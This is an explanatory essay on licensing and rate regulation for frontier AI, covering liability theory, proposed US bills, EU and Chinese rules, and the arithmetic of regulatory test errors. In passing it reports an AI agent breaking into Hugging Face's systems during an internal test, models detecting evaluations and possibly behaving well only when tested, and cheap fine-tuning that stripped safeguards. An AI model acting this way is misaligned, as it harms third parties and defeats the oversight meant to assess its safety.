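# Long-run performance of licensing and rate regulation for AI training and deployment

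## What licensing and rate regulation are for

Licensing and rate regulation are two ways for a government to control an industry. Under licensing, a firm needs a public authority's permission before it can carry out a certain activity. Under rate regulation, an authority controls the prices a firm may charge or the return it may earn on its investment. Governments license nuclear reactors, vaccines and radio stations, and they have long regulated the rates of electricity and telephone companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability. Some legal scholars have since suggested regulating AI companies' prices as well.

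An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. In training, the developer runs data and practice problems through the program on specialised chips and adjusts the numbers until the results improve. Deployment means putting the model into use, either by the public or within the developer's own company. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and laws usually identify such models by the computation used to train them or by the size of the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counts five to ten American firms that build them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown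 about 3.5-fold each year since 2020.

### Two separate problems

The case for licensing starts from an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. If a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, neither the developer nor its customers pay for the harm to patients. Competition does not fix this and can make it worse, because a developer that spends money and time on safety may lose ground to a rival that does not. A licensing requirement lets the government stop the activity before it causes harm.

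Rate regulation is a response to market power, a firm's ability to keep its price well above its costs without losing its customers to rivals. The classic source of lasting market power is natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the usual definition, which is that one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could, or C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity.

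Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion, serving one customer for a year costs $10, and there are 100 million customers. A single firm spends $1 billion on training and $1 billion on service, or $20 per customer. If two firms each train a model and take half the customers, each spends $1.5 billion, and the cost per customer rises to $30. The second training run is a waste for society. It is also a bad investment, because two firms with equally good models will cut prices towards the $10 cost of service, and neither will recover its $1 billion. Once one firm leaves the market, the other can charge far more than $20. A rate regulator tries to keep the single low-cost supplier and hold its price near $20, counting a fair return to investors as part of the cost.

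Whether AI fits this pattern is disputed. In 2023 *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described high training costs and very low serving costs as pushing towards natural monopoly. By November 2024 *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) was describing fierce competition. Sixteen laboratories had overtaken the original GPT-4, the OpenAI model that had led the field a year before, and many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This is weaker evidence against natural monopoly than it seems, because the two firms in the example would also charge prices near running cost until one of them gave up.

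Goldstein and Salib make a better argument, based on imitation. Training the best model in the world is enormously expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap. If a follower in the example can do it for $100 million and wins half the customers, its cost is $12 per customer, so the leader cannot hold a price of $20 for long. One firm is still cheaper than two, but the waste is small, and the threat of entry does much of what a price regulator would do. The remaining concern is the price of the best model during its months in the lead. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that in national defence, cheap capability by definition lags behind what an adversary may have, so for buyers in that position a model six months old is a poor substitute. Still, the market-power case for regulating AI currently looks weaker than the externality case, though it would become stronger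 if followers fell further behind.

Licensing and rate regulation cannot replace each other. A price ceiling does nothing to make a model safe. Requiring a safety licence will not lower prices and may raise them, because it keeps out everyone without a licence.

### From disclosure to licensing

Licensing is the most demanding of several ways to deal with harm to third parties. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, compare it with disclosure, registration and audits. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, is the least demanding because the developer doesn't have to do anything in advance.

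| Instrument | What the developer must do | What it lets a government do |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Pay for harm after a court finds it responsible | Nothing in advance; courts act once a victim sues |
| Disclosure | Publish facts about the model, such as its training data or test performance | Inform buyers and critics, and punish false statements |
| Registration | Give an authority information about the model | Know who is building what, and respond when something goes wrong |
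| Audit | Let an examiner check the model or the firm against a standard | Rely on checked facts instead of the developer's word |
| Licensing | Apply, meet the criteria and wait for approval | Refuse, attach conditions, and later withdraw permission |

These labels are used loosely in practice. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, the longer essay behind the brief by Guha and colleagues, mentions American pesticide "registration", which is in effect a licence because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before it approves the use. A practical test is whether a developer can go ahead if the authority never replies. It can if it only has to register, but not if it needs a licence.

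### Rules in advance or payment afterwards

Liability costs little to run and leaves decisions to the firm, so requiring a licence is justified only if liability is not enough. In the standard account, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the private party or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the whole harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

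A formal model from the year before shows how these interact. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, lets a firm spend an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society is best off when the firm chooses x to minimise

x + p(x)h.

A firm that faces only liability minimises something smaller:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

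where q is the chance that victims sue and y is the value of the firm's assets. The term min(h, y) is the lesser of the harm and the assets, since nobody can collect more than the firm has.

A firm with $20 billion might cause an accident that does $100 billion of harm, and have an even chance of being sued for it. Its expected liability if the accident happens would be $10 billion, a tenth of the damage. A precaution that costs $150 million and lowers the probability of the accident by one percentage point would reduce expected harm by $1 billion but save the firm only $100 million, so a firm that considers only its own finances would not take it.

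A rule set in advance avoids this problem, because the firm must comply whatever its assets or its chance of escaping suit. But the regulator in the model cannot see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard for all, suited to the average risk. Safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. Regulation does better than liability when firms' assets or their chance of being sued is low enough, or when firms are similar enough for one standard to fit them. The best policy is often to use both. The standard can then be lower than it would be alone, because liability pushes the more dangerous firms to go beyond it. If firms' assets or their chance of being sued is very low, however, liability adds nothing and the best policy is the standard alone.

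Whether an AI company could pay for an accident depends heavily on the accident's size. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, considers a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. Small developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt, and the outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic would depend largely on whether investors put in more money. Those judgements use finances from mid-2025, and the largest startups have grown a great deal since. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) considers damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Friedman thinks that no AI firm could cover either amount, though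 Trout's figures suggest that the richest companies might survive a $125 billion bill. They certainly would not survive one of $16 trillion.

Whoever causes a harm also has a real chance of never being sued for it. Shavell's examples are harms that are hard to trace to their source or that are spread thinly over many people. Harm done with a model that anyone can download and alter may well be of this kind. In the extreme case, a catastrophe could leave no working legal system in which to sue, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* observes.

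Differences in knowledge favour liability over regulation, because developers understand their models better than officials do. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States go into government. An extension of Shavell's model has an exception for cases where the regulator knows something about the danger that all the firms underestimate. An intelligence agency's knowledge of who is trying to steal or misuse models might be an example. Running costs also favour liability, because courts enforcing a negligence rule need to examine conduct only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check every firm (Shavell 2012). But there are only five to ten American frontier developers, so the expense is bearable, and a regulator could study each firm separately instead of imposing one average standard.

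These conditions support requiring advance permission where AI could cause catastrophic harm, but give little support for requiring it elsewhere. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer or violates a copyright, the victim can usually find the developer, and the developer can usually pay. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most such losses.

### What the regulator cannot see

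Shavell's regulator lacks only one piece of information, the harm that each firm might do. Real regulators know less than that, and economists divide this information asymmetry into two forms. Hidden information is a fact about the firm's situation, such as the minimum cost of a training run or how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon. Hidden action is effort, such as how hard managers bargain with chip suppliers or how thoroughly the safety staff search for dangerous behaviour.

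A regulator cannot tell from a developer's reported costs how much was unavoidable and how much came from a lack of effort. Suppose that two developers each report spending $1 billion on a training run. One had a hard design and could not have done it for less, while the other could have done it for $800 million with more effort. If the regulator lets both recover whatever they spend, neither has a reason to economise. If it allows both $800 million, the first cannot cover its costs. If it allows both a fixed $1 billion, the second will cut its costs and keep $200 million as rent, meaning profit beyond what it needs to stay in business. Safety test results are ambiguous in the same way, since a developer can find no problems either because its model is safe or because it did not look very hard.

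Some facts about AI are unknown to both the firm and the regulator, and no penalty or reward can make a firm reveal what it does not know. A commentary on Fryer's *The Economics of Regulating AI* notes that young companies sometimes do not know their own type, meaning the facts that the regulator would like them to reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise describe the dangerous properties of models as murky and contested, and they conclude that for now the chief task of regulation is arguably to produce evidence about the risks.

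### Judging performance over decades

Long-run performance here means how much harm a regime prevents, how it affects costs and prices, whether new firms can still enter, and how quickly it adjusts when the technology changes.

Prevented harm matters most and is the hardest to measure. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the chance of a decade without one is about 90 percent, and a licensing system that halves the annual risk raises that to about 95 percent. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence of whether the system worked, so the evidence has to come from near misses, inspection findings, and other industries.

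Costs and prices are easier to observe. They include the regulator's budget, firms' spending on compliance, the value of products that arrive late, and what customers pay. Examples collected by Korinek and Vipra suggest how quickly firms can enter the market and adjust. xAI reached third place in a widely used ranking of models 17 months after its founding. Less than 20 months after GPT-4 appeared, OpenAI had updated it seven times and cut the cost of producing a given amount of output by 92 percent. By then, a price ceiling set at the original cost would have been about twelve times the actual cost.

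A regime can do poorly on several of these measures and still be better than any available alternative, so it has to be compared with arrangements that could actually exist. One alternative is no regulation, which in practice means relying on liability, insurance, competition and developers' voluntary commitments. The United States is close to that position now. According to the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, an executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators and ruled out interpreting the order as authority for mandatory licensing, though bills introduced in Congress this year would go further.

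Rate regulation can also cost people more than it saves them. In the earlier example, suppose that an unregulated monopolist would charge $25 for a service that costs $20. If a regulator's procedures and mistakes add $6 per customer, people are worse off than if they had paid the monopolist's extra $5. Goldstein and Salib add that the prospect of some market power encourages firms to invest in innovation, and they would leave AI prices unregulated for now. A regulator's priorities can also move away from what its designers intended. *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), a Brookings commentary by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, describes how American broadcast licensing shifted from protecting the public towards protecting the businesses that held the licences.

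In Shavell's terms, liability without regulation becomes more effective as developers grow richer and less effective as their models become able to do more damage. So a licence that adds little in one decade could be badly needed in the next, or the other way round.

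## How a licence to train or release a model would work

At the May 2023 Senate hearing where Altman proposed a licensing agency, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a safety review before wide use, like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review of medicines, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Licensed developers would have to manage risks, test their models before release and report incidents.

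In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues explained why ordinary product rules might not be enough. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developer expecting them. Safeguards on a released model often fail against determined users, and abilities spread quickly once other people copy or steal the model. Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety standards, a duty to report to government, and some means of enforcing both, such as licensing, which they thought suitable only for the riskiest activities. A later bill in the 2023–24 U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing.

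### Six points at which a regulator could stop a developer

A licensing law has to specify which activities need permission. For AI there are six candidates, and most proposals use only some of them.

| Gate | What the developer submits | Who tests | What the regulator decides | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for the developer | Ownership, finances, security and safety procedures | Inspectors examine the firm, not a model | Whether the firm may build frontier models at all | Refusal or loss of the licence |
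| Large training run | Planned computation, expected abilities, test plan | Inspectors check the plan and the security | Whether the run may start, and where it must pause | Order to stop, fines |
| Internal use | Early test results, planned access and monitoring | Evaluators inside the company | Which staff and which automated tasks may use the model | Order to switch the model off |
| Public release | Full test results and safeguards | A government laboratory or an authorised private body | Approval, refusal or approval with conditions | Ban on release, fines |
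| Major modification | The change and fresh test results | The same testers, looking at what changed | Whether the old approval still applies | Return to the approved version |
| Withdrawal | Incident reports | Investigators | Whether to slow, suspend or shut down the model | Daily fines, criminal penalties |

Permission for the developer resembles a bank charter. Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework for such charters, the National AI Charter Act, in October 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, a new federal authority would approve the others, and each charter would need renewal every ten years. Executives would certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury. A charter has the advantage of covering what a firm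 does between releases, such as how it guards its models against theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan also prefer regulating firms to regulating individual models. But Jayapal's framework does not define an AI company. A decision made once every ten years also can't settle whether a particular model is safe, so the framework adds a separate federal approval for high-risk systems.

A gate before training is awkward because there is no model to test. The regulator can at least find out in advance whether a run is big enough to need permission. A common approximation for the computation is

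C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that it trains on. A model with 1 trillion such numbers and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, twelve times the level at which the European Union's heaviest duties begin. What the model will be able to do afterwards is much harder to predict. The decision would have to rest mainly on the developer's security and on its commitment to pause for tests at agreed points.

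Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments before training in an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* also quotes him as saying that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well it acts as its developer intends). A regulator reviewing models before training might order a similar delay. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, it would make companies suspend advanced development until regulators had set safety requirements, and would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions.

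The case for requiring a licence for internal use became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal test using an unreleased model, so a licence for public release would not have applied. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover a similar incident, because it applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

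Internal use has no obvious starting date, though. Engineers run half-trained versions of a model all the time, and a rule that treated each run as a deployment would halt ordinary work. A workable rule would probably apply from an event an inspector can observe, such as the first time the model gets internet access or begins to work on its successor. Amodei's outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop more advanced ones.

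Most people who talk about licensing AI have public release in mind. The developer hands over its results and gives testers the finished model, and the regulator might approve it only for certain customers or only with a filter on questions about pathogens. If customers use the model over the internet, it stays on computers that the developer owns or rents, so a regulator that approved it by mistake can still have it switched off. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and no later order will get them back. It seems reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before that kind of release.

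A regulator also has to decide which changes to an approved model need a new approval. If each of the seven early updates to GPT-4 had needed one, the regulator would have reviewed more or less the same product eight times. But if no update needs approval, a developer can get permission for a weak model and then make it stronger. The American AI Security Act, a House bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would require a new review after "substantial modifications", a phrase the regulator would largely have to interpret for itself. The amount of computation used in a change is a poor guide to whether it is substantial. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The FDA has a partial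 solution for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan of future changates together with the tests each change must pass, and changes within an approved plan need no new application.

Withdrawal matters most when the earlier checks have failed. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum ordinary fine would exceed the daily revenue of the smallest ones. But a system that earned $20 billion a year would bring in $55 million a day, and its owner might find even the emergency fine cheaper than obeying. Fixed fines are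 therefore probably not enough on their own. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill from July, would also allow criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Three proposals for frontier models were under consideration in the first week of December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

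Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government authorises to assess developers, would do the testing. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

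The SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November and the text of a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and public use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This is close to the combination of standards and liability that performs best in Shavell's model. The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. In a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety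 Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes the emergency power to stop a model as a targeted power for serious and immediate danger. This power would take effect almost at once, and most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills. They are right about coverage, because only government evaluators inside the company could foresee something like the Hugging Face breach. But MONITOR may be stricter in one respect, because a developer can't release a model until the regulator approves it. Under SAFE, a developer that has met the standards and completed the tests can release its model unless the regulator blocks it. An overworked agency would therefore delay safe models under MONITOR and let dangerous ones through under SAFE.

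The FRONTIER Act has two versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original in July. The original would have barred states from adding their own substantive duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The bill would license auditors rather than developers. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an under secretary of commerce would license these verification organisations, and developers would publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. Penalties would reach up to $1 million per violation per day, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

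Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but no bill text had followed a week later. The revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The revision contains no binding federal safety standards. An auditor could establish that a developer had followed its own safety plan, but a developer with an undemanding plan would pass. Safety would then depend almost entirely on the power to block dangerous models, with no standard for when to use it. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

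None of this is close to becoming law. The Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, by Lau and colleagues' count. That is short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), AP expects some help from sceptical Republicans, but also resistance from President Trump to anything that might hold the industry back.

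### Restrictions without a statute

The executive branch restricted models in 2026 without waiting for Congress. Trump's order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury and two security agencies were to design classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as "covered". The order was weaker than an earlier draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that Trump rejected that draft on 21 May, hours before the planned signing.

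Although the order had ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement ten days later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of its newest models, Fable and Mythos. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day. On 30 June, in a notice quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls.

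The episode is good evidence that the US government can stop a commercial model within hours when the model runs on its developer's own systems. It was a poor licensing decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not made the order public, so other developers could not learn from it what would make a model unacceptable. Export control is also badly suited to most safety purposes, since it depends on who uses a model and not on what the model can do. If Anthropic had found a way to exclude foreigners, an American criminal would still have been free to use Fable. The government also disclaimed licences on 2 June, demanded one on 12 June and dropped the demand on 30 June, which gives a company very little to plan around.

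In a statement carried by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. LawAI, a legal research group, had opposed the draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act, but thought a similar bill with somewhat stronger federal powers and less interference with state law would be an excellent first step.

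The administration then negotiated with the whole industry, and in September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. A White House task force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, so the United States may already have something like a release licence, though no law defines it.

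### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act comes close to licensing but does not require a licence. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to send the Commission a safety report before putting such a model on the market, but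 no developer has to wait for the Commission's response before releasing a model.

China calls its system filing, but it works as a licence for services offered to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) require a security assessment and a filing from any service that could influence public opinion. In practice, the provider tests its own model and submits the results to the provincial office of the internet regulator, and officials then run their own tests before the service can open. The regulator had completed 346 filings by the end of March 2025. Research and internal use are exempt.

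That number is only limited evidence that licensing AI is practical, because the Chinese officials mainly measure what a model says. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw 1,000 of them at random and get acceptable answers to 90 percent. Much of the content concerns politics, discrimination and other forbidden speech. An official can mark an answer by reading it, but nobody can mark a model in the same way for its likelihood of helping with a biological weapon or escaping from a test environment, the dangers the American bills address.

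### Whether AI meets the conditions for approval

Approval regulation is a licensing system in which the firm must run tests and the regulator uses the results to allow or refuse the next step. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compared frontier AI with medicines, where this system is most developed, and doubted that simply copying it for AI would work. Their comparison implies that, for approval regulation to work, the regulator must be able to identify the product and the firm, measure the risk, observe development and testing, and enforce its decision.

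AI meets the condition about the firm fairly well, since the few American frontier developers are all well known. The product is harder to define. Unlike a medicine, which is a fixed molecule, a model changes with each update and can do more when a customer connects it to other software. One company may train the model, another adapt it and a third sell the finished service, and the danger may come only from the combination.

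Measuring the risk is the hardest part. Regulators of medicines can count heart attacks in a trial, but a catastrophe caused by AI has no past frequency from which to estimate a probability. Carpenter and Ezell describe this as Knightian uncertainty, in which even the odds are unknown. Regulators can test models for dangerous abilities instead, but a model, unlike a drug, could behave well only when it can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models records of both tests and real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. For a random pair of one test and one real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for a human baseline. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP in December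 2026 that understanding why models act as they do is becoming harder as they grow more powerful.

Tests are still useful. A model that finds a way into a well-defended network during a test has that ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Test results are much better grounds for refusing a licence than for granting one, and a regulator that treats a clean result as proof of safety will sometimes be wrong.

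The condition that the regulator can observe development is not met at present, though a law could change that. A drug company needs the FDA's permission before it gives a new compound to people, so the agency knows of a trial before anyone knows the result. An AI developer can test in private as often as it likes and publish only the flattering results. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE draft, would fix much of this, but they would need access to the failed tests and unreleased models, and the skill to understand them.

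Enforcement works well against large companies that run their own models, as the June directive showed, but badly against developers abroad and weights that are already public. It also needs staff, an objection that Guha and colleagues raised against licensing in 2023, along with the lack of agreed criteria for a safe model. Both objections still apply. According to the forum post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, the draft that preceded the July bill authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts, while the bill did little more than define the new office. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewing a different proposal for government tests before release, argues that any such requirement binds only as far as the testing agency can keep up with releases. It adds that four years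 after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

A broad system of approval for AI products would therefore be premature. Conditions look much better for a narrow system that covers a few large developers, puts evaluators inside them and refuses permission when a test reveals a specific dangerous ability. It would still miss dangers that nobody knows how to test for.

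### Constitutional limits in the United States

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. In the 1990s the government required export licences for encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish source code. A panel of a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licences were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before a new decision, so the question stayed partly open. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech.

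A developer who wants to publish weights could rely on these cases. The government would answer that nobody reads weights to learn another person's ideas, and that the licence concerns what the model can do. If a court agreed, it would apply a looser test, which asks whether the rule serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and avoids burdening much more speech than necessary. A licence based on a model's ability to attack computer networks would have a fair chance of passing, but one based on the opinions in its answers, as China's partly is, would almost certainly fail. Training and internal use look more like conduct than publication, so requiring a licence for them is probably safer in court than requiring one to release weights.

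A general export law is a weak basis for control over the country's leading AI models. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political significance, and control over these models could well be such a question. The export law also exempts most decisions from the usual court review of agency action, which leaves a company mainly with constitutional claims, such as a denial of fair notice. A statute like MONITOR or SAFE would remove the doubt about authority and could provide for hearings and appeals.

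A licensing scheme would also need to make the regulator decide quickly. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about Maryland's film licensing law, the Supreme Court held that a censor must act within a short, fixed period, and must go to court to block a film and bear the burden of proof there. If courts treat the release of a model as speech, they are unlikely to uphold a scheme that lets the regulator leave applications unanswered.

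## Delay and error in approval decisions

A regulator deciding on an application can err by approving a dangerous product or by refusing or delaying a safe one. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, call these Type I and Type II errors, borrowing the terms from statistical testing.

In September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx worldwide, after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An epidemiologist at the FDA suggested that the use of Vioxx instead of similar drugs had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. The usual example of harm from delay is the late arrival in the United States of beta-blockers, which reduce strain on the heart. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, estimated that the delay of one of them caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting knew of no study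 that had confirmed or refuted that number.

The families of Vioxx patients could sue and reporters could interview them, but nobody can name a person who would have lived if a beta-blocker had arrived sooner. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to lean towards refusal. The difficulty of identifying people who died because of a delay also helps the official's critics, since nobody can easily check their estimates of the lives lost.

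The difference in visibility between the harm from approving a product and the harm from withholding it is probably smaller for AI. Fable's users noticed immediately when Anthropic shut it off in June, while a company that is hacked may never learn which model the attacker used. But a model that is never released has no users to miss it, and a catastrophe would be impossible to overlook.

### What a test result is worth

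Take an invented industry in which 5 percent of new models are dangerous. A test flags 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| Result | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 | 30% |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 | 1.2% |
| All models | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

The chances in the last column follow from Bayes' rule:

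P(dangerous | flagged) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

P(dangerous | passed) = (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.012

Most flagged models are safe, simply because safe models are so much more common to begin with. Whether the regulator should refuse them anyway depends on what each error costs. Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous model, B the benefit lost by holding back a safe one, and p the chance that the model is dangerous. Refusal is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or

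H/B > (1 − p)/p.

The right-hand side is 95/40, or about 2.4, for a flagged model and 855/10, or 85.5, for a model that passed. If a wrong approval is less than 2.4 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, the regulator should approve every model without testing. If the ratio is between 2.4 and 85.5, it should follow the test result. Above 85.5, it should refuse even the models that pass.

If a safe model is worth $1 billion and a dangerous one does $20 billion of harm, following the test costs society $295 billion per 1,000 models, compared with $950 billion for refusing them all and $1,000 billion for approving them all. If a dangerous model instead does $100 billion of harm, following the test costs $1,095 billion, which is more than the cost of refusing them all. A regulator worried about catastrophes would therefore have to either refuse every model or find better evidence.

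A second test of the same quality would be enough if its errors were independent of the first test's. Only two dangerous models would pass both, along with about 770 safe ones, and the cost would fall to about $380 billion. But if a dangerous model passed the first test because it detected that it was being tested and behaved well, it would probably pass the second for the same reason. Real regulators also don't know what share of models is dangerous. The example assumes 5 percent, and if that is wrong, every other number in it changes.

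### Approval as waiting for evidence

The second test takes time, which the arithmetic above ignores. Several economic models treat approval as a decision about when to stop collecting evidence. In the model of Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, an agency watches the results of trials on a product whose true danger is μ. The harm observed up to time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where z(t) is random noise and σ sets how strong the noise is. At the start the agency knows only how much danger varies among products, a variance s. After watching for a time t, its remaining uncertainty about μ is

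S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²).

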